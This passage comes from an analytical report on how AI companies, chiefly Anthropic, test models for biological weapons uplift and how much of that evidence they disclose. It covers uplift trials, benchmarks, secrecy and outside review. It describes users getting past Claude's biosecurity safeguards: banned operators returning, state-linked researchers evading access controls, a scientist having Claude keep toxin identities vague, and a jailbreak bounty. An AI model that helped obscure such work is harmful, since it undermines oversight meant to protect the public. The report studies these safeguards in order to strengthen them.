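| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result for Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

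The small sample supports that judgment. Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.8. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, above the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same confidence interval calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.5, which fits Anthropic's decision to leave that model at ASL-2. However, the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

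The upper threshold makes less sense. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the control group's 25 percent is 125 percent. If the maximum score was 100 percent, even perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 4, so no result could have met Anthropic's standard for significant additional risk. Anthropic offered an alternative standard, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, that was impossible too, because the control group was only 75 points below the maximum.

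Unlike RAND's 2023 exercise, the trial found a large difference, but participants still only had to write a plan, and every one of them made at least one critical error. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for a real attempt and wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model whose details are not in the system card.

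### The other tests

Anthropic published a threshold for most of its other tests, and the results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two multi-step virology tasks | Above 80% (below 50% would count as reassuring) | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the average for virologists | Above it, as the previous model had been |
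| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on at least 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, a benchmark of general laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts used | Human level on three |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | No fixed threshold | Much greater risk at some stages, critical errors at others |

The multi-step virology tasks were the strongest sign of danger, since one score was above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in. But both scores counted only the model's best performance over five attempts. Anthropic explained why this can mislead when it discussed a different test, on creative biology. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test, or 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. An attacker might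 not know which attempt was best on the virology tasks either, although counting the best attempt is more cautious because it makes a company less likely to underestimate a model.

The red-teamers were Deloitte staff who spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They thought the remaining errors would have stopped many real attackers. Their judgment could cover aspects of the problem that no benchmark did. But readers have only a short summary of it, and other specialists might have rated the same conversations differently.

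Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor each beat experts on just over half of the 33 weapons questions, though Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. It did not publish a rule for combining the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a slightly lower score on the virology tasks, or a ratio of 2.2 in the planning trial, would have led to a different decision.

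### Acting without proof

To show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have needed evidence that people with basic training could use it to make and use a weapon that was otherwise beyond them. None of its tests could provide this. Ruling the capability out required evidence that the model was well below the threshold, which the planning trial and the virology tasks no longer provided. Anthropic therefore wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections.

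The decision therefore does not prove that Claude can help beginners build weapons, but the lack of proof is not a sign that the model was safe either.

Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. This is useful because a poor test leaves the company less able to rule out danger, and so should lead to more protection. If the policy required proof of danger first, a poor test would make release easier. But the policy works as intended only if Anthropic, which judges the quality of its own tests, is honest about how poor they are.

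Anthropic's announcement leaves some doubt about whether its policy required the ASL-3 protections. Under the rule above, a model needed them if Anthropic could not place it well below the threshold. Yet Anthropic described its decision as a precaution that the policy allowed, and wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing was reassuring. It also gave a practical reason, which was that using the protections early let its engineers find problems before they became essential. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected to need them soon.

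### Epoch AI's review

Ho and Berg published a review of eight developers three weeks after the release. They found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had reported no biological tests. Anthropic had reported ten kinds of biological evaluation for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind and Meta had reported less.

Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They are the easiest tests to compare between companies and over time, but most of the public ones had *saturated*, meaning the best models scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Models scored below human experts on most of these benchmarks in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they were clearly above the experts and approaching perfect scores.

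The private tests were harder to interpret. Anthropic did not publish the rubric that Deloitte used to grade the plans, for example, so readers cannot know what a score of 63 percent means. Companies sometimes have security reasons for omitting details, but Ho and Berg doubted that these explained all the gaps.

They also found it rare to know how one company's model would do on another company's private test. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4 in general, yet nobody outside could tell how much it would have helped the participants in Anthropic's planning trial. A person comparing the two system cards might conclude that Claude was more dangerous, when the main difference was that Anthropic had tested more thoroughly. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial with human participants for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. (It gives "none"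 for OpenAI and Meta, although both had run trials on earlier models.)

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests lacked detail and hardly addressed the physical obstacles that sceptics emphasise, such as getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. The two conclusions are consistent, because Anthropic had not claimed strong evidence of danger, and weak tests gave it good reason to doubt that the model was safe. But the same argument applies to any similarly capable model whose developer has published no tests, and four of the eight companies had given the public no basis for ruling out that their models were dangerous.

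### What the system cards left out

Critics of system cards had no agreed list of what a good one should contain until August 2025, when researchers from several organisations published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting on benchmarks about chemical and biological risks. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profit groups. Its checklist covers, for instance, how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, whether the safeguards were on, how human experts did, and which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

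The standard covers how well a developer describes a test. A useless benchmark would therefore score well if it were fully described, though the description would let readers see that the benchmark was useless.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts separately marked most of the tests, then settled their differences with the third author. They also sent their marks to the companies for comment. The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones.

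Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met in full. This total overstates how well each company reported, because it counts the best reporting of each item across all three reports. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23 criteria, even in part, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

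None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question from any of its biological or chemical benchmarks. None fully described its model elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other techniques used to get the best performance from a model. Without that description, readers could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from testers who did not try very hard. No developer stated exactly what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it weighed them together.

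Some omissions would have been easy to fix. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. That comparison showed steady improvement but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

These were among the most detailed reports available, so most others would probably have scored lower. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they had a stake in the standard, and they accepted that other people might mark some items differently. STREAM does not cover red-teaming or trials with human participants, so the review left out the planning trial, on which Anthropic partly based its decision.

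### One virology test in two formats

Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other common benchmarks, partly because people cannot simply look up the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results from some version of the test in 2025.

In the easier format, the model picks one correct answer from a list. In the harder one, it gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with five statements, a random guess would succeed one time in five in the first format and about one time in 32 in the second.

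OpenAI used the easier format in its report on o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, so a reader would have thought OpenAI's models had stopped improving at practical virology. When SecureBio tested the same two models in the harder format, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent, a relative improvement of about a quarter. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its limit and could no longer show progress. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation of the harder one, but OpenAI did not explain how this choice might affect the results.

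The format also affects comparisons with people. The virologists' average of 22.1 percent comes from the harder format, in which o3 scored 44 percent, about twice their score. Comparing their average with o3's 59 percent from the easier format would make the model look nearly three times as good as the experts. Either way, o3 beat the virologists, but using the wrong figures would exaggerate its lead and hide its improvement over o1.

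Anthropic used the harder format and treated the virologists' average as its threshold. It called the test saturated because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed that threshold. Ho and Berg disagreed because models were still far from a perfect score. They were right that the test could still measure progress, but it could no longer help Anthropic rule a model out. It also did not separate the models that Anthropic wanted to treat differently, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2, were above the virologists' average too. Sonnet 4 scored below the older Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic thought it somewhat more capable at several other biological tasks.

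### Motives on both sides

A company can avoid the extra work and delay of a worrying result without falsifying anything, by testing a model only with its safeguards on, prompting it carelessly or scheduling the tests too late for anyone to examine the results properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions that developers write their reports on these tests to aggressive commercial schedules, and cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's research as warnings from other fields.

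Anthropic avoided some of these problems by testing versions of Claude without safeguards and using the highest scores from any version in its internal report. But it still chose the tests, thresholds and outside firms.

Companies can also gain from exaggerating the danger. A frightening test result can serve as advertising for a powerful model, and a reputation for caution may win a company customers and influence over regulation. Small competitors could also find it harder to afford compliance with strict rules based on such results than the companies that helped inspire the rules. These motives are a reason not to take an alarming system card entirely at face value, but they do not show that any particular result is exaggerated.

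ASL-3 safeguards need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. A company would not want to impose this on its customers merely for publicity, which is some evidence against exaggeration. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on one of its newest models by about 85 percent, to reduce false alarms. It continued to block some work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including in virology and toxicology. Such a large cut suggests that the original safeguards had considerably burdened biologists.

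A company's announcement that it has turned on its safeguards also doesn't prove that they cover everyone. In the same month, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in its own protections. The company's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. It deserves some credit for reporting the gap, which outsiders would have had little chance of finding from its system cards.

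### What outside testers can check

Governments and non-profit organisations can reduce the dependence on companies' own tests. The main ones Ho and Berg name are the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), SecureBio and RAND. An outside tester can give the same questions to models from several companies, which no developer can easily do with its rivals' unreleased models. It can also prompt a model in its own way to check whether the model still scores as low as the developer reported.

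Outsiders with enough access can check the parts of a test that a company does not publish. Anthropic wrote that it shares its complete assessment, including results it considers too sensitive to publish, with the partners who test its models before release. STREAM recommends that an independent body, such as a national AI institute, examine the details a company leaves out and confirm in the company's report that it has seen them. Readers would still have to trust a reviewer, but one who does not work for the developer.

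Outside tests at the time were less frequent than the companies' own and sometimes less transparent. In May 2024 the British institute published an evaluation of five LLMs from major developers, and RAND tested more than 30 across several studies. In two of these projects the testers did not name the models, so readers could learn how capable AI was in general but not which products to worry about. Outside testers may also not get the newest models before release, and a company can usually get an answer faster by running the test itself.

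When a company says that a government institute tested its model, the institute may not have examined the biological risks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, lists red-teaming with CAISI in its chapter on weapons but covers the British institute's testing in a different one.

Anthropic's arrangement for nuclear weapons risks relies least on the company's own testing, since Anthropic runs no such tests internally. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the models and gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. The agency's testers have access to secret information and have no product to sell, but the public learns even less about the results than it does for biology.

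### The judgments of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced its single biological question with two. In its newer system cards, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can do so with novel ones. The CB-1 question is close to the one Anthropic could not settle in 2025. Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies safeguards accordingly, so most of the uncertainty is now about CB-2.

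Anthropic quickly became less confident that its models could not help develop novel weapons. In May 2025 it considered Claude Opus 4 far from being able to help experts develop them. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reaches the same conclusion about CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

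Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test among the evaluations for CB-1, a year after Anthropic had called the test saturated. By then, a high score could hardly have changed anyone's mind, though a low score would have been surprising and worth investigating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1, explained its CB-2 verdict more fully. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the higher category. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's argument in 2025 relied more on numerical thresholds. Specialists now have to decide which of a model's failures would matter in a real weapons programme, and readers cannot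 check that decision against a published score.

In 2025, Anthropic warned that gradual changes could hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not treat its creative biology test as strong evidence that a model was safe. Comparing a model with its predecessor has the same weakness. If each of five new models is 10 percent better than the last, none will differ much from its predecessor, but the fifth will be about 60 percent better than the model before the first. The persistent weaknesses of Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore more reassuring than its similarity to Mythos 5.1.

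Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company may well have had good reasons, since its understanding of the threat had been preliminary in 2025. But it made its June judgment before the change and its September judgments after it, so the similar verdicts do not necessarily mean that the models met the same standard.

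Like OpenAI's "High" category, CB-1 reflects both a model's abilities and a decision about how to protect it. When Anthropic "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it commits to safeguards even if it has not observed anyone make a known weapon with the model's help.

The CB-2 judgment matters more because some customers can get the newest model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

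## Secret tests and withheld details

Anthropic publishes only part of the evidence behind its judgments about biological weapons. Governments, research institutes and individual scientists also withhold evidence, for various reasons. The reason affects who else could check a claim when the public cannot.

### Four reasons for withholding evidence

Governments classify information when they think disclosing it would damage national security, as with the nuclear-risk tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration runs on Anthropic's models. Under a White House memorandum of October 2024, the agency was to use classified threat information and restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The public knows that the tests take place, but not what the questions are, how the models scored or what result the agency would consider bad. Readers therefore cannot judge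 whether a model passed easily or barely. Classification also affects studies that use no secrets. The National Academies committee could not compare its conclusions with what intelligence agencies knew.

Scientists withhold information they consider hazardous even when no law requires it. Kevin Esvelt, the senior author of the 2023 MIT classroom study, shared some of his chatbot conversations with the New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share, according to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026). To find out who is right, readers would have to compare the answers with the published literature, but they can't do this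 for the conversations Esvelt withheld, which are presumably the most worrying.

Test designers also keep questions private so that the answers do not leak into the training data of new models. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built the LAB-Bench biology benchmark, published about 80 percent of its questions and kept the rest private. If a model scores 80 percent on 400 published questions but only 60 percent on 100 similar private ones, it has probably memorised some of the published answers, because the gap is nearly four times its standard error. However, readers cannot judge whether the private questions are clear or their answers correct. Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, this one no longer applies once the designers retire the test, and only hazardous questions then need to stay private.

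Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or training method. Ten months later it published its biological trial of the same model. Without knowing the training data, readers could not judge whether GPT-4's weak answers came from gaps in that data that OpenAI could easily fill in the next version. Because OpenAI gave its commercial and safety reasons together, outsiders could not tell which details it would have published if it had no competitors.

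### Classified testing in the United States

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum set a slower schedule for biology than for cyber or nuclear threats. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department had 180 days to complete its first evaluation of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge. For chemical and biological threats, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities needed for those tests. The memorandum gave no deadline for a first classified result in biology.

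The memorandum also told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two leading models for risks that included biological weapons. The institute was to share its findings with the developers, other agencies and the president's national security adviser, but the memorandum did not require it to publish them.

A classified biological test can look like weapons research. The memorandum directed the agencies to consider safeguards against their evaluations being misconstrued as "offensive capability development". International law bans biological weapons, so if a government secretly studies how well AI could help someone make them, other governments may reasonably question its purpose, and the secrecy could itself create a security problem.

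The deadlines for the roadmap and the pilot project fell in May and July 2025, after President Trump took office. The agencies were supposed to send the roadmap to the national security adviser, so they could have finished it on time without the public hearing about it.

In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) dates the new one to 5 June and describes it as an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called Biden's memorandum "outdated" and said it had burdened AI adoption. Trump's decision cancelled the old instructions on biological testing, but agencies could have continued the testing under other authority.

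Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order and the new memorandum as signs of a more cautious policy. That may be true in general, but the order is weak evidence of greater caution about biology, because Fudan University describes its testing framework as voluntary and concerned with cyber capabilities.

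Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that in September 2026 the US government still relied on voluntary consultations with AI companies. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. This is a modest demand, because a government could confirm that it had reviewed a model without revealing secret results.

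Government testers publish some of their work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described how AI's biological and chemical abilities had changed over time, but did not give a separate verdict on each model. Since September 2025, CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has published evaluations of named Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's, that compare their performance, cost and security with those of American models. When a government tests an American model for biological risks, the public may learn of the test only from the developer's system card, which can omit the result.

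People with security clearances can still tell the public what they think. Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Some of these experts may have seen classified evidence, but the percentage doesn't show how many had or how good that evidence was. It also combines those who think AI has already increased the risk with those who only expect it to.

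### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of weapons-relevant research with Claude that it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

| What the scientist was working on | What happened, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A grant application to make a virus spread better and evade immunity, for work at a military research institute | Safeguards blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit the project's research materials |
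| A study of how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Older, weaker Claude models helped for several weeks, mainly with data analysis and study design |
| A grant application on how certain viruses disable immune defences | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with stated medical aims | The safeguards mostly did not intervene |
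| The redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | The safeguards mostly did not intervene, and the scientist told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic disclosed several weaknesses in its own safeguards. It banned the accounts behind the military institute's application, but their operator returned within days. The safeguards also let most of the toxin research through, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left these weaknesses out, so including them makes the rest of the report somewhat more credible.

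Anthropic said it withheld the names of institutions and countries because the people involved were working scientists, whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and identifying them could put them in danger. Unlike the four reasons above, this one was meant to protect people who might be innocent. Anthropic also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, although it named the virus or virus family in three of the cases.

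An outside expert would especially need the names of the institutions and countries. Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that to judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has one. Anthropic disclosed little of this information, such as that one institute was military and that governments supported some of the work. Koblentz pointed out that the US military also studies diseases that could threaten its troops, and that all the pathogens in the report were existing public health problems. He concluded that nobody could determine from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme.

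Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity because the subject was politically sensitive, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists wanting the same help from AI as their American and European colleagues.

Two experts who reviewed the report before its release were much more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world evidence that bad actors were trying to use AI covertly to build pathogens.

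Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's report. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon. Weber's experience may help him recognise a weapons programme, but the report lacks the evidence readers would need to check his conclusion. Volz writes that Weber and Monarez reviewed the report but does not say they saw the scientists' conversations with Claude, so their alarm does not independently confirm the report.

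The cases are also weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models had given the scientist studying the animal virus only limited help. Claude Opus 5's one-hour grant application was more impressive, but it described work at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. People at such a laboratory can presumably write a grant application themselves, so Claude may only have saved them time. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get past its access controls, and wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude.

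Only Anthropic has the underlying records, and they are incomplete. The company could not always see the content of conversations, and some requests that Claude refused went to another company's model. Gounder noted that Anthropic did not reveal which model or whether it had answered. Anthropic shared its findings from the military institute case with government authorities and other AI companies. Governments could compare the findings with their own intelligence, but they might have to keep the results secret.

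Small omissions can also lead to exaggeration when other people report a finding. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and wrote that some could also have harmful uses, but didn't say how many. Anything from one or two to about 17 would fit that description. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips told CNN's readers that there were about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". The Congressional Research Service was more careful in its November briefing for Congress, repeating that the people were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert any harmful intent.

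Anthropic also had interests at stake. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), it published the report while planning to sell shares to the public. It also concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users, similar to how it already offered its Mythos models. Weber also wanted to restrict access to trusted researchers, and the policy may well be right. But Anthropic chose the five cases and acknowledged that they were not typical misuse, so they cannot show how often such restrictions would stop a dangerous project or obstruct a harmless one.

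### Checking evidence without publishing it

STREAM accepts an independent reviewer's attestation in place of details that are too sensitive to publish. This makes it harder for a company to use security as an excuse for a test it never ran properly. But a reviewer can confirm that the missing details exist without confirming that the test was good. Readers also need to know who the reviewer was, what they saw, who paid them and whether they agreed with the company's conclusion.

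Readers learn more if the outside reviewer publishes a separate judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not reached its threshold for help with novel weapons. However, the reviewers thought that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models, a warning that a one-sentence attestation of their agreement would probably have left out. They urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments, and they wanted all major releases to come with reviews like one that SecureBio had done of a recent Anthropic risk report.

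Sharing more details privately with auditors would let them check things that no public review can, such as whether graders applied the scoring rules consistently. The main difficulty is keeping auditors independent, because they have a reason to soften their criticism if the company chooses them and can stop sharing data with them. A government could choose the auditors instead, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and be accountable to a government agency.

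Outsiders can also test some claims without seeing company records. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who find a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing ChatGPT's biological safeguards. A competition like this can reveal that the safeguards are weak, but not how much the model would help an attacker who bypassed them.

Publishing redacted examples costs less than an audit. A company could publish a harmless question of the same kind and difficulty as the hazardous ones in its test, which would give readers a much better idea of what skill the test measures. The company would have an incentive to pick a flattering example, so it would be better for an outside reviewer to draw a few questions at random and remove the dangerous parts. Redaction works less well for Anthropic's five cases, because an expert would need the missing names and affiliations to tell a weapons programme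 from ordinary science.

Tiered access lets qualified scientists work with the hazardous material themselves. The best-known example is an October 2025 paper in *Science* on the software DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer and found that the software missed some of the new versions. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing.

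Publishing the redesigned sequences in full would have helped other scientists check the result, but might also have helped someone get a dangerous order past a manufacturer with outdated software. The team therefore arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to control access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and vets applicants' identities and their reasons for wanting it. Approved scientists can repeat the analysis and publicly dispute its conclusions, which a reader who has only an attestation cannot do.

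The need for such arrangements will probably grow. In November 2026 the White House released a policy requiring scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Institute of Standards and Technology must develop ways to test this screening. Realistic tests will need sequences that look dangerous, and the institute could not safely publish all of them.

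Somebody has to pay for the vetting and decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Guerra, an expert at RAND, told Axios in August 2026 that tiered access should cover the biological datasets most open to misuse, while governments invest in new data for curing diseases. Axios warned that restricting public data could slow scientific progress. Scientists without a well-known institution behind them would be burdened most. If the rules exclude entire countries, legitimate scientists there have a reason to evade them, so evasion is a weaker sign of bad intentions.

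### How much to withhold

The case for withholding details is strongest when publication could do irreversible harm and a few trusted people could check the evidence instead. The account of failed steps that Walsh wanted from RAND, for example, might help many researchers, but nobody could take it back once an attacker had read it. One capable attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if almost all the other readers were harmless. Vetted reviewers can provide much of the benefit of outside criticism without giving attackers the information.

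However, secrecy hides mistakes as well as dangerous information. Gary Marcus could challenge OpenAI's statistics because the company had published its results, and RAND's published scores let readers work out how large an effect its exercise might have missed. None of these figures would help anyone make a weapon. A small group of approved reviewers might have overlooked the same problems, especially if they had helped design the tests or depended on the company for access.

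According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt and other scientists worried that news stories about dangerous chatbot answers could guide attackers, but they also hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that the companies cannot fix problems that no expert has warned them about.

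Organisations can usually publish their methods and results while withholding the dangerous content. Sample sizes, score ranges, error margins and the thresholds for action rarely reveal how to make a weapon. Scoring rules are harder to publish safely, because a detailed description of what makes an attack plan good would help an attacker, so private review makes more sense for them. Esvelt's dispute with the AI companies is also about withheld content. Independent specialists could compare his transcripts with the published literature and report how many answers went beyond it, without printing any of them.

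## Two reviews that reached opposite conclusions

Two papers published within two weeks of each other in June 2025 reached opposite conclusions about AI and biological weapons. Both relied largely on public evidence, so secrecy does not explain every disagreement on the subject. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and twelve colleagues called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that chatbots released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon.

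The two reviews disagreed on a question of fact, whether people can learn laboratory work from written advice. They also made different assumptions about who has to prove what, and were partly concerned with different people.

### The case against an immediate threat

Peppin and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2024 and published the final version in a computing conference's proceedings in June 2025. Four of the thirteen authors worked for companies that build language models, three at Cohere and one at Mistral. Two came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the other seven from universities. Cohere and Mistral had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, and Mistral was one of the four developers for which Ho and Berg found no reported biological tests. But most of the group worked elsewhere, and one of them, Stephen Casper of MIT, was arguing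 for more regulation of AI at the time.

Their first premise is that anyone who claims that a model increases biological risk needs a plausible account of how it would contribute to harm and a sound way to test that account.

The second premise is that tests of chatbots had found little. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies: the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's exercise, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, and a trial in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without fully describing its methods or statistical significance. They noticed that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four, so the studies were less independent than they looked.

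Third, they argued that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs. They described a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention, through an idea and biological data, to a living organism that someone has to test and release. They knew of no experiment that connected better information from a chatbot with success at any later step.

Peppin and colleagues' last premise concerned biological tools, which still made unexpected mistakes on the tasks they were built for. Improving them depended on data that were expensive to produce and often privately owned. Peppin and colleagues thought only states and sophisticated users could do much harm with the tools.

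They concluded that the published literature did not support the claim that current, publicly available chatbots significantly increase biological risk. They added that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility altogether.

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the conclusion. If the studies were as immature as Peppin and colleagues thought, they could not show whether chatbots increase the risk. Yet the paper also states that access to information through chatbots "does not meaningfully increase the risk". In the caption of their table, Peppin and colleagues describe every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's teams with a chatbot scored slightly lower than those without one, and the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

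The group updated its evidence before final publication but kept its conclusion. In the January 2025 version, it quoted OpenAI's view that its o1 models posed limited risk because making a biological threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It later replaced this passage with one on newer models, including OpenAI's Deep Research. The group quoted OpenAI's finding that Deep Research met the threshold for medium risk, but left out the same document's warning that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. It also cited the Virology Capabilities Test as a promising method without mentioning that o3 had outscored most of the virologists who took it.

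### The case that tests understate the risk

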